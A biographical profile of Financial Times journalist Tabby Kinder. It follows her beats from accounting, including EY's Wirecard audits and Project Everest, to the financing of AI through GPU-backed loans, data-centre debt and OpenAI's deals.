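# Tabby Kinder: a Financial Times career from the Big Four accounting firms to the financing of AI

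## Kinder's posts and beats, from London to San Francisco

Tabby Kinder is a British-trained financial journalist who joined the *Financial Times* (FT), the London-based business newspaper, in July 2019. Kinder first covered tax and accounting, then finance in Asia. In 2022 the paper created a post for Kinder in San Francisco as West Coast financial editor. Kinder has repeatedly covered auditing by the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the financing of AI companies and their data centres.

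A newspaper beat is the field, industry or region that a reporter follows continuously. Kinder's beats have changed every few years, but nearly all have concerned finance and the firms that serve it.

### Lawyers, hedge funds and accountants

Kinder took a bachelor's degree in English literature at the University of Sussex and a master's in journalism at Goldsmiths, University of London. Kinder's early jobs were in the specialist press, as a senior reporter and news editor at *The Lawyer*, which covers the legal profession, and then at *Financial News*, a Dow Jones publication. Kinder's exact title at *Financial News* is a little uncertain. Graham (2019), in *FT hires Kinder for tax, accounting beat*, gives it as alternative investments correspondent, while Roush (2020), in *FT names Kinder its Asia financial correspondent*, gives it as hedge fund correspondent. The two are compatible because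 hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and the wealthy, are a well-known type of alternative investment. The industry uses that term for most things other than ordinary shares, bonds and cash.

In 2017 Kinder won best newcomer to financial journalism at the State Street Institutional Press Awards. Kinder also freelanced for outlets including *The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *Vice* magazine and *BBC News Magazine*, according to Roush.

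Kinder's last job before the FT was as professional services correspondent at *The Times*. According to Graham, the beat included Britain's largest accountants, law firms and auditors. It also covered insolvency and restructuring, which deal with companies that cannot pay their debts. A reporter on that beat sees auditors both as large businesses and as the people who signed off the accounts of a company that later failed.

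Kinder's move to the FT involved little change of subject. She announced it on Twitter on 28 June 2019 and became the paper's tax and accounting correspondent the following month. She held the post for about fifteen months, during which Wirecard, the German payments company that EY audited, collapsed.

On 30 September 2020, Roush reported that the FT had made Kinder its Asia financial correspondent. Her new beat covered a region instead of a profession, and she held it for a little under two years.

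### The San Francisco post

Kinder next took the newly created role of "West Coast financial editor", according to InPublishing's *Financial Times announces three appointments in the US*. The FT announced at the same time that Jennifer Hughes was returning to the paper as US markets editor and Eric Platt was becoming senior corporate finance correspondent in New York.

The announcement almost certainly dates from mid-August 2022. InPublishing's article is undated, but the trade site Talking Biz News published the same news. In that site's list of FT stories, which runs from newest to oldest, the item appears just below *FT's Dempsey moves to commodities beat* (Roush, 2022), which is dated 18 August, so the appointment was public by then. It was probably only days old, because the InPublishing article's serial number is three lower than that of an item InPublishing dated 19 August. The year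 also fits the Milken Institute's *Jennifer Hughes* profile, which dates Hughes's return to the FT to 2022.

The FT wanted Kinder to cover San Francisco as a centre of finance as well as invention, including the growth of venture capital firms into major financial players. Her beat was the overlap between technology and finance, from Big Tech to new start-ups, with particular emphasis on crypto. The FT had recently launched Cryptofinance, a digital hub and weekly newsletter on digital assets. It presented the three appointments as part of a wider expansion of its American finance coverage.

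The FT had advertised a similar post some time earlier, for a San Francisco reporter on venture capital and fintech (financial technology). In the advertisement, which Talking Biz News reproduced, the FT described what it does best as "follow the money". Kinder brought years of reporting on funds and accountants to the same approach. The 2022 job description did not mention AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the lending and investment that followed fell within her beat of technology and finance.

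Kinder's title did not make her head of the San Francisco bureau. Richard Waters had held that position since 2002. In March 2024, when the FT enlarged the bureau, its former banking editor Stephen Morris succeeded Waters, who became technology writer-at-large. Roush (2024), in *FT expands its San Francisco operation*, describes how the FT divided the work among the people it named. The table adds Kinder's beat as the FT described it in 2022.

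| Reporter | Role | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Morris | San Francisco bureau chief | Alphabet, Microsoft, Tesla, semiconductors, emerging fields including AI |
| Tabby Kinder | West Coast financial editor | Technology and finance, venture capital firms as financial players, crypto |
| Michael Acton | San Francisco correspondent | Apple and other hardware makers |
| Cristina Criddle | Technology correspondent | West Coast AI start-ups, regulation of AI companies |
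| George Hammond | Reporter | Venture capital |
| Camilla Hodgson | Reporter | Amazon, ecommerce, the gig economy |

These beats overlap. Hammond covered venture capital, which had been a large part of Kinder's brief two years before, and Criddle's and Morris's beats both included AI companies. In New York, Platt's 2022 brief covered the growing role of private capital in lending to companies. A large private loan to an AI start-up could fall under any of their beats.

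### Shared bylines

That overlap makes it harder to say what Kinder reported. A single name in a byline is fairly good evidence of whose story it was, although editors and colleagues may have contributed. When a byline has several names, a reader can tell that each person took part, but usually not who found the documents, persuaded a source to talk or wrote the final text.

The FT expects its reporters to work this way. Its advertisement for a correspondent to cover Meta, *San Francisco Correspondent*, listed sharing tips and bylines as essential and said the successful applicant would work with technology, finance and deals reporters in San Francisco, New York, London and China. The American operation alone had nearly 90 editorial staff around the time Derek Brower took over its daily running, after the 2024 presidential election, according to MediaPost's *Derek Brower To Serve As U.S.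 News Editor Of 'Financial Times'*. A joint byline is therefore evidence that Kinder and colleagues reported something, but not grounds for giving Kinder sole credit for the scoop.

### Start-ups, defence and Peter Thiel

In San Francisco, Kinder also covered subjects other than AI finance. In June 2023 Kinder wrote about venture capital flowing into defence start-ups. A March 2024 story used data from Carta, which keeps share-ownership records for private businesses, to report that start-ups were giving employees smaller equity awards. A September 2024 story was about Hone Capital, a Chinese-owned investor. All three fit Kinder's 2022 brief because they concern who invests in young technology companies and who gets a share of them.

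Kinder's beat also led to an appearance on the FT's technology podcast, *FT Tech Tonic*, in an episode released on 8 July 2025 about Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal and Palantir. The episode closed a series on Donald Trump's relations with technology leaders, which had already covered Tim Cook, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. The presenter, Murad Ahmed, spoke to the FT columnist Gillian Tett about Thiel's political philosophy and to Kinder about his influence in Silicon Valley. Thiel's circle, which included Vice-President JD Vance, was by then a political subject as well as a financial one.

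The programme still introduced Kinder as the FT's West Coast financial editor, nearly three years after the appointment. It is unclear whether Kinder holds the post in late 2026. The paper has continued to rearrange its California staff. Roush (2026), in *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief*, reported on 2 April that Hammond would keep covering venture capital and AI in the new job. On 29 July, Roush (2026), in *FT's Platt to become LA bureau chief*, reported that Platt, by then responsible for the FT's private credit coverage, was moving to Los Angeles. Neither notice mentions Kinder, but this is weak evidence either way because such notices seldom discuss colleagues whose jobs have not changed.

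## Reporting on auditors: EY, Wirecard and the plan to split the firm

Kinder covered accounting in 2019 and 2020, an industry with a conflict of interest at its centre. Investors and lenders rely on audits, in which an outside accountant checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. But the company being audited pays for the audit, and the Big Four earn most of their income from other work, mainly consulting and tax advice. An audit partner who challenges a client's figures risks losing the audit fee and may also damage relations with a company that colleagues hope to advise.

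Independence rules bar an accounting firm from selling many kinds of advice to a company it audits. The rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not end it, because the firm can give up the audit and bid for the advisory work instead.

An accounting firm can also have overlapping roles at several companies, as KPMG did in the Wirecard case. Teixeira's master's thesis on the warning signs at Wirecard draws on FT reporting to describe the company's largest acquisition, a €340m purchase of Indian payment businesses in 2015. KPMG audited the fund that sold the businesses and advised it on the sale. Wirecard later hired KPMG for a special audit of its own accounts, and KPMG's report did not mention the earlier work. There is no sign that the earlier work softened the report, in which KPMG said it could not verify Wirecard's cash.

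Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, tried to deal with the conflict inside the firms. In July 2020, during Kinder's last months on the beat, it asked the Big Four to run their UK audit practices separately from their other businesses, though auditors and consultants would still belong to the same firm. Each audit practice would have its own profit and loss account and its own board, and audit partners' pay would not persistently exceed what the practice earned. The regulator wanted plans by October 2020 and full separation by June 2024.

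Such a separation changes what auditors have to gain or lose by challenging a client. A few days earlier, the FT had reported a more basic failure at Wirecard, where EY had not asked a bank how much money was in an account.

### How a bank confirmation works

A bank confirmation is a statement of a client's balance that the auditor gets directly from the bank. The auditor takes the client's list of accounts, finds a reliable address for each bank and sends a request. An authorised person at the bank replies to the auditor, who checks the answer against the client's books and looks into any difference. The client permits the bank to answer but should not handle the request or the reply. Confirmations are useful because a company that has invented a deposit can also invent a bank statement, but cannot easily get an honest bank to confirm the balance.

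The procedure can still fail, as Brian Fox, a former accountant, explained to Kahn (2020) in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*. Auditors often take the bank's contact details from the client without checking them. Parmalat, the Italian food group that collapsed in 2003, directed its auditor's request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers. Other fraudsters have bribed or coerced a bank employee into replying on genuine letterhead. Auditing standards therefore require auditors to check the authority of the person who replies as well as the balance, but Fox thought auditors very rarely checked the person's authority.

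Fox had a commercial interest in the subject, having founded Confirmation, whose electronic network carries these requests between auditors and about 5,000 banks. The banks Wirecard named were not on the network, so EY could not have used it to check them. But Fox's main point does not depend on his product, and the Parmalat case supports that point.

### What EY reportedly did at Wirecard

Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence to process payments, partner companies did so on its behalf and it settled with them through accounts at Asian banks. A trustee in Singapore supposedly held the money in escrow, keeping it safe for the parties to the deal. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020, after disclosing that €1.9bn of its cash probably did not exist.

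The FT published its report on EY the next day, and The Irish Times ran a syndicated copy titled *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. People with first-hand knowledge told the FT that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1bn. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

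These sources were anonymous, but a separate person briefed on the details supported what they said. That person said that OCBC had received no query from EY about Wirecard in those years, that it had no banking relationship with Wirecard, and that the former trustee had no escrow account there. If so, a request to the bank's proper address should have exposed the problem at once. OCBC declined to comment, and EY would not discuss the details of its work. A senior auditor at another firm called independent confirmation of bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

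Wirecard told its auditors that the money had moved from OCBC to banks in the Philippines late in 2019. KPMG's special audit could not obtain original documents from the banks to prove that the deposits existed. In June 2020 the Philippine banks told EY that the paperwork it had seen was spurious and the accounts did not exist. These direct replies from the banks exposed the fraud, and EY had reportedly not sought the same kind of evidence from OCBC.

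In August 2020 prosecutors in Singapore charged a director of the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, with falsifying letters about money that the firm supposedly held in escrow. Teixeira writes that the charges covered letters from 2016 that listed balances of €47m, €66.4m and €30m, and a claim of €177.5m a year later.

On paper, the partner business in Asia produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, but the reported revenue never brought cash into Wirecard. Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the German parliament appointed as special investigator, examined how EY had tested that revenue in 2018. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, another syndicated FT story, Wambach concluded that EY had apparently tested it only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. If the balances were false,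 the evidence for the profits was therefore unreliable too.

### Who reported it

The syndicated copy of the June 2020 report doesn't name a reporter, but Teixeira's bibliography credits the FT original, dated 26 June, to Olaf Storbeck, Tabby Kinder and Stefania Palma. Kinder very probably shared the byline, since the entry, though second-hand, includes a headline, date and web address.

The three reporters' fields suited the story. Storbeck covered German finance from Frankfurt, Palma reported from Singapore and Kinder covered accounting. Kinder may have found the rival auditors quoted in the article, but the joint byline doesn't show who did.

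Kinder did not expose Wirecard either. Dan McCrum began questioning its accounts in the FT in April 2015, more than four years before she joined the paper. Storbeck wrote some of the most important later stories about EY without a co-author. According to one from September 2020, a whistleblower at EY had warned in 2016 that a Wirecard manager in India had offered an EY auditor "personal compensation" to approve manipulated sales figures. Teixeira writes that EY replaced its local audit team but that nobody investigated the alleged bribery attempt.

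### EY's defence and the regulator's decision

EY defended itself on the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, describing an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world and arguing that "even the most robust audit procedures" might miss such a scheme. Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor at Würzburg university, told the FT that confirmations from third parties were not enough and that the auditor needed full control over how they were delivered.

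A corrupt employee at a real bank might deceive even a careful auditor. But EY's argument applies only to an auditor who has carried out the robust procedure, and the FT had reported that EY did not do so for three years.

Later findings mostly supported Lenz. Wambach's team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY data, including 40,000 emails, and concluded that in the audits for 2014 to 2016 EY had missed signs of fraud risk, had not fully followed professional guidelines and had accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions. EY maintained that its German auditors had worked professionally and in good faith, and that the fraud had deceived them. At the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive Markus Braun and two other former managers, presiding judge Markus Födisch said that EY could have acted differently and exposed the matter more than a year sooner.

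It is less clear why EY would skip so basic a step. Teixeira treats the audit fees as a warning sign. They nearly doubled in 2015, to just over €1m, and reached €2.3m in 2018. These sums are small for a firm of EY's size, so they are a weak explanation on their own. EY also had a strategic reason to value Wirecard, which joined the DAX 30, Germany's main share index, in 2018. EY audited fewer companies in the index than KPMG or PwC and had long wanted more. None of this proves that anyone at EY deliberately ignored problems at Wirecard.

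Apas, the German audit regulator, had to decide whether EY's conduct was careless or criminal. In late 2020 it told Munich prosecutors that it had found evidence of possible crimes, but stressed that this view was preliminary. EY responded by quoting the chief prosecutor as saying there was not enough evidence of criminal behaviour. Storbeck reported that the prosecutors objected that EY had taken the words out of context, and said they were still examining the matter.

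The Paypers' *EY banned over Wirecard work* (2023) reported on 3 April that the German audit regulator, Apas, had fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on listed audit clients in Germany for two years. A year later, an FT story syndicated in The Irish Times as *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) gave the regulator's reasoning. People with direct knowledge of the investigation said Apas had judged the audits at least negligent, and some of them grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent.

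That distinction could be worth billions of euros. According to the FT, German law would cap EY's liability in any civil case at €4m if there was no criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal against the sanctions in March 2024, though it disagreed with some of the findings. A person familiar with discussions at EY said the firm was "rather pleased". The ruling did not bind prosecutors or the civil courts. Apas declined to comment, so the public account of its reasoning comes from unnamed people.

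Investors are still seeking compensation. Thousands of them had hoped for a ruling against EY in a model case, a German procedure in which one court decides questions common to many lawsuits. A Munich court ruled against them in February 2025. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, upheld that decision in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). *Wirecard* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that it did so because the old law on model cases did not cover claims against an auditor.

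*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they want to resume individual lawsuits that had been on hold. The court ruled on the form of the proceedings and left open whether EY must pay damages. The verdict in the criminal trial is due on 14 January 2027, after four years of hearings, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

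### Project Everest

While these cases continued, EY's leaders worked on a plan, called Project Everest, to separate the firm's audit and consulting businesses. The consultants and much of the tax practice would form a new publicly listed company. The auditors would remain in a partnership, with a smaller group of tax and other specialists to support them.

The planned split went much further than the separation the British regulator had requested, because the two businesses would have had different owners. Auditors would no longer have had colleagues trying to sell consulting to the companies they audited. The plan also had a commercial purpose, which was to free EY's consultants from limits on working for or with audit clients such as Alphabet and Amazon.

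Project Everest would have left another part of the conflict of interest in place, since a company would still have paid the firm that audited it. It also would not have directly addressed the failings at Wirecard, because an audit-only firm could just as easily neglect to write to a bank.

The plan became public in May 2022, and in September EY's global leaders approved it and agreed to put it to the partners. They could not impose it because EY is a network of national firms owned by their partners. Executives at the American firm, the largest in the network, objected most to the division of the tax practice. Auditors need tax specialists to check the tax figures in a large company's accounts, and tax advice also brings in steady income, so the American audit partners wanted to keep more of the tax practice.

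EY abandoned the project in April 2023 after its American executives refused to go ahead. The work had reportedly cost $600m. The Financial Times podcast episode *How EY's Project Everest collapsed* covered the months of negotiation inside the firm and the plan's failure despite support from the global leadership. News of the Apas sanctions had come out earlier in April.

By then Kinder had long since left the accounting beat.

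| Date | Events in auditing | Kinder's post at the FT |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Wirecard collapses, and the FT reports on EY's bank checks | Tax and accounting correspondent |
| July 2020 | The British regulator asks the Big Four to separate their audit practices | Tax and accounting correspondent |
| May 2022 | Project Everest becomes public | Asia financial correspondent |
| September 2022 | EY's global leaders approve the plan | West Coast financial editor |
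| April 2023 | Apas's sanctions become public, and EY abandons the plan | West Coast financial editor |

The guests on the FT's podcast were Stephen Foley, the paper's US accounting editor, and Michael O'Dwyer, its accountancy correspondent. EY has large national firms in Asia, so Kinder could have contributed to a story about the plan while covering finance there. But unless a byline shows she did, credit for the FT's reporting on the split should go to Foley, O'Dwyer and the colleagues who shared their bylines.

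## Reporting on how AI is paid for: chip loans, data centre debt and OpenAI

In November 2024 Kinder reported that large financial institutions had lent more than $11bn to companies based on the companies' holdings of Nvidia chips. The lenders included the investment firms Blackstone, Pimco, Carlyle and BlackRock. Much of the lending was private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The investment site TipRanks credited the story to Kinder.

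The borrowers were neoclouds, newer companies that rent out computing power for AI. The best known were CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda Labs, according to moomoo's *Wall Street Frenzy Creates $11bn Debt Market for AI Groups*, which reposted the opening of the story. They had bought tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. A company with a short credit history would struggle to borrow billions of dollars without collateral, but it could pledge the chips.

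### How a chip loan works

The neocloud usually sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and borrow the money. The subsidiary pledges the chips to the lenders, along with a customer's contract to pay for their use. The customer's payments go first to electricity and other running costs, then to interest and loan repayments. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or find another customer.

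*How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, traces the market to 3 August 2023, when CoreWeave closed a $2.3bn loan that it could draw in stages. It puts the cost of such borrowing at about 14% that year. The rate was high partly because nobody knew what a used AI chip would be worth several years later. Chips lose value as faster ones come out, and a wave of defaults would put many used chips up for sale at once.

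Lenders deal with this by making the borrower repay the whole loan in instalments. 9fin, a news service on debt markets, reported that this feature and a high single-digit interest rate helped attract investors to one CoreWeave loan. The amount owed falls as the chips age, but it may not fall as fast as their value.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A neocloud buys $100m of chips with $30m of its own money and a $70m loan at 10% interest. It repays $14m of the loan each year for five years. The table compares the remaining debt with two guesses at the chips' resale value.

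| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips lose $20m a year | Chips lose half their value each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56m | $80m | $50m |
| 2 | $42m | $60m | $25m |
| 3 | $28m | $40m | $12.5m |
| 4 | $14m | $20m | $6.3m |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $3.1m |

If the chips lose $20m a year, the lenders could sell them at any point and recover their money. But if the chips lose half their value each year, the debt exceeds their value from the end of the first year until the loan is almost repaid.

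That gap does no harm while a reliable customer keeps paying. Suppose the customer pays $40m a year and running costs are $10m. The neocloud has $30m left for its lenders, and in the first year it owes them $21m ($14m of the loan plus $7m of interest). But if the contract lasts only three years, the neocloud will still have $28m of the loan to repay when it needs a new customer. If rents have halved by then, it would take in $20m and have $10m left after costs, but owe $16.8m that year. The lenders could seize the chips, but they would be worth only $12.5m.

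Real prices have fallen steeply too. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, cites an index of short-term rents for Nvidia's H100 chip, compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. A neocloud with a long fixed-price contract would not have been affected until the contract ended.

### The market in 2026

By 2026 the interest rate on a chip loan depended mainly on who had agreed to rent the chips. In March CoreWeave borrowed $8.5bn in what it called the largest deal of its kind, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The loan, backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19bn, received an investment-grade rating, which means the rating agency considered default unlikely. CoreWeave agreed to pay 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight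 lending in dollars.

In August CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6bn, on worse terms than in March. Moody's and Fitch both rated the loan below investment grade, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) attributes part of the difference to the stronger contracts behind the March loan. Lenders charged more for the August loan, which CoreWeave guaranteed, than for the March loan, which rested on Meta's contracts. The March lenders had no general claim on the parent company, with certain exceptions, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

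The August loan has the same timing problem as the invented example. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The lenders have some protection because they financed only 70% of the cost of the chips and because, from the end of 2026 at the latest, the borrowing subsidiary must bring in at least 1.35 times what it owes them in each period. This test should give early warning of trouble, but it doesn't guarantee new customers in year four, when the average contract will have ended.

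Wing VC concludes that lenders' security lies more in the contracted payments than in the chips. It estimates that CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate when the customer is one of the largest technology companies and 4.5 to 5.5 points when the customer is weaker, for broadly the same hardware. On a $1bn loan, the difference is $22.5m to $32.5m a year. Kinder's 2024 story presented the chips as the basis of the lending, as they were when the market began.

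Smaller neoclouds without such customers had a harder year. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk had a stake in that claim, since his company SpaceX had just borrowed heavily to buy chips and stood to gain if rivals could not. Feeley, who quotes him, makes a narrower and more convincing claim, that lenders want repayment from a source that doesn't depend on the price of computing power. CoreWeave could still borrow on that basis. In early December it set terms on a six-year, $4.3bn loan to buy equipment for Meta's contract, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

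Nvidia has begun to support weaker borrowers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens it to a central bank for the companies that buy its chips. Alternative Credit Investor's *Nvidia taps US alts giants for $500bn AI financing* (2026) reported that in August Nvidia also announced partnerships with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and others to find more than $500bn for its customers' AI infrastructure. Those customers include neoclouds and AI labs.

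Nvidia's backing reassures lenders because Nvidia is far richer than any neocloud. But a slump in demand for AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales just as its promises to neoclouds fell due. Wing VC similarly says that across the market, customers, lenders and Nvidia appear to share the risk, but all depend on continued demand for AI.

### Moving data centres off the balance sheet

In December 2025 the FT calculated that technology groups had moved more than $120bn of data centre spending off their balance sheets, so the debt did not appear as their own borrowing. They used special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate companies that each own one project and borrow for it. An ordinary subsidiary would not have been enough, because a parent normally has to include the borrowing of any company it controls in its accounts.

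Meta, Musk's xAI, Oracle and CoreWeave had made the most use of these deals, according to a summary of the analysis by the technology news site Fudzilla. The money came from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo, Blue Owl Capital and banks such as JPMorgan. Oracle accounted for about two-thirds of the total, according to EnterpriseAM. Catenaa's headline, *Tech Companies Moved Over $120Bn Data Centre Debt Off Books* (2025), is slightly inaccurate because the $120bn also included equity, the money that owners put in.

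The subject fits Kinder's beat closely, but no confirmed byline shows that Kinder worked on the analysis.

Hyperion, the data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, is a good example of how an SPV works. The vehicle raised about $30bn in October 2025: $27bn in loans, with Pimco as the largest lender, and $3bn in equity from Blue Owl. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the joint venture behind the project and Meta owns 20%.

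The investors' money pays for construction. Meta will rent the buildings from the joint venture when they are ready. The rent will cover the interest and gradually repay the loans, and the rest will go to the owners. This arrangement lets Meta use a data centre without borrowing the $27bn itself.

Meta announced that the lease would have a first term of only four years, with options to extend. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease that has begun as a liability on its balance sheet, but only for the years it is committed to or is reasonably certain to use. A short first term can therefore keep the liability far below the cost of the building.

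It also creates a risk for the lenders, whose loans last much longer than four years. Meta reduced that risk with a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the site has lost too much value, it will pay towards the shortfall, up to a limit.

City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* describes Meta as committed to decades of payments. This overstates the contract, though the lenders clearly expect Meta to stay. City AM also says the structure costs about $6.5bn more than ordinary borrowing, nearly a quarter of the amount borrowed.

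Meta had reasons to pay so much. Because the debt belonged to the SPV, Meta looked healthier on paper and could more easily raise another $30bn in the ordinary bond market, according to The New York Times' *Debt Has Entered the A.I. Boom*. The lease also lets Meta leave if it doesn't need the site, although the guarantee could make leaving expensive. The deal offers investors a steady income from one of the world's richest companies, with a building as security.

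The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is more worried about these deals. Its *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls them "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt but mostly sit outside the company's balance sheet. According to the paper, trouble could spread if a vehicle had to replace its loans just when private credit funds were pulling back, or if a fall in the value of data centres forced technology companies to pay out on their guarantees. Banks are also exposed because they provide credit lines to the vehicles, as are insurers that invest in private credit.

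Meta can probably afford Hyperion, and the lease and the guarantee are both in the notes to its accounts. But it is harder for an outsider to judge how many similar promises would fall due together in a downturn, because each deal has its own terms.

Estimates of the total vary widely because they measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's had counted $662bn of data centre leases that five large technology groups had signed but that had not yet begun. Most of that amount will be added to the companies' balance sheets as the buildings open. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, a news report from July 2026, used a wider measure that included chips and servers on order. It put Oracle's share at $273.3bn at the end of May, more than 30 times the figure four years earlier. The companies disclose these amounts in notes to their accounts, so "hidden" is a strong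 word, and the report itself calls the practice legitimate.

Adding the FT's $120bn to either figure would be a mistake because it could count the same data centre twice. The FT counted money from investors, while the other two counted payments that technology companies had promised to make. Those payments could include a data centre's rent, which could also be used to repay loans in the FT's total.

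### Loans that depend on OpenAI

Hyperion's lenders rely on Meta, which has large profits, but other data centre loans depend directly or indirectly on OpenAI, which was losing money. In November 2025 the FT calculated that OpenAI's partners were on course to borrow almost $100bn tied to the company. The syndicated copy in The Irish Times, *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), has no byline, so Kinder's involvement is unconfirmed.

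The total had three main parts. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30bn to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres. Blue Owl, Crusoe and others relied on deals with OpenAI to service about $28bn of loans. Banks were discussing a further $38bn of loans for Oracle and the developer Vantage. OpenAI had little debt of its own and had not used its $4bn credit facility. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

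The financing of OpenAI's first American data centre, in Abilene, Texas, shows who would bear the losses. Blue Owl and Crusoe set up a joint special-purpose company, which borrowed about $10bn from JPMorgan to build the site. Oracle leases the site for 17 years and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments help Oracle pay the rent, which the special-purpose company uses to repay JPMorgan.

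If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. If Oracle also failed to pay, JPMorgan could take the land and buildings but could not demand the money from Blue Owl or Crusoe. The SPV limits the developers' losses but leaves Oracle and the bank exposed to the project.

Oracle had already sold $18bn of bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI, and analysts at KeyBanc expected it would need to borrow $100bn over four years. By then, OpenAI had signed $1.4tn of deals for computing power over about eight years, an average of $175bn a year. It expected its annualised revenue to reach $20bn by the end of 2025. To pay for the deals, it would have to grow very quickly, raise a great deal of outside money, or both.

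### Microsoft's talks with OpenAI

To raise money on that scale, OpenAI, which had begun as a non-profit, was trying by 2025 to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company that could eventually sell shares to the public. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13bn, had to agree to the change.

On 18 June 2025 Kinder reported, with Cristina Criddle, Rafe Uddin and George Hammond, that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from its talks with OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg carried a Reuters summary the next day, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). The two companies disagreed about several issues, including how much of the new company Microsoft should own. They had discussed stakes of 20% to 49%, according to Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*.

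Microsoft's existing contract gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, so it could wait, or even walk away from the talks, without ending the partnership. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to complete its plan, and delay threatened OpenAI's ability to raise money.

The FT story was more cautious than its most striking claim. heise's *Microsoft wants to sit out the contract with OpenAI until 2030* notes that, according to the FT's sources, the two companies were talking almost daily and Microsoft expected a good outcome. Microsoft had considered pausing the talks but had not decided to. The sources were anonymous, and a company in a negotiation can benefit when the other side reads that it is willing to leave. The report could still be accurate, but it was more evidence of Microsoft's bargaining position than a forecast.

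The companies reached a final agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth around $135bn, and extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's contracts for computing power, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy from Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept control of the company.

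### Anthropic, 2026 and Kinder's own views

Three weeks later, on 19 November, Kinder and Hammond discussed OpenAI's finances in *What's the deal with OpenAI's deals?*, an episode of the FT podcast *Behind the Money*. Its description focuses on how a heavily loss-making company could pay for $1.4tn of deals and what systemic risks (the danger that one company's failure will bring down others) the deals might create. The episode is good evidence that Kinder was one of the FT's specialists on how OpenAI pays for computing power, but the description does not include Kinder's conclusions.

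No story about Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, can be confirmed as Kinder's, and neither can any story published in 2026. Kinder may have written some that can't be confirmed, because the FT keeps most of its articles behind a paywall and sites that summarise them often credit only the newspaper.

There is also no confirmed statement by Kinder about AI safety, the dangers of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. Kinder's stories about risky loans are not evidence of a view on these subjects, since a financial reporter would cover such loans whatever they thought of the technology. Kinder's X and Bluesky accounts may contain more personal remarks.
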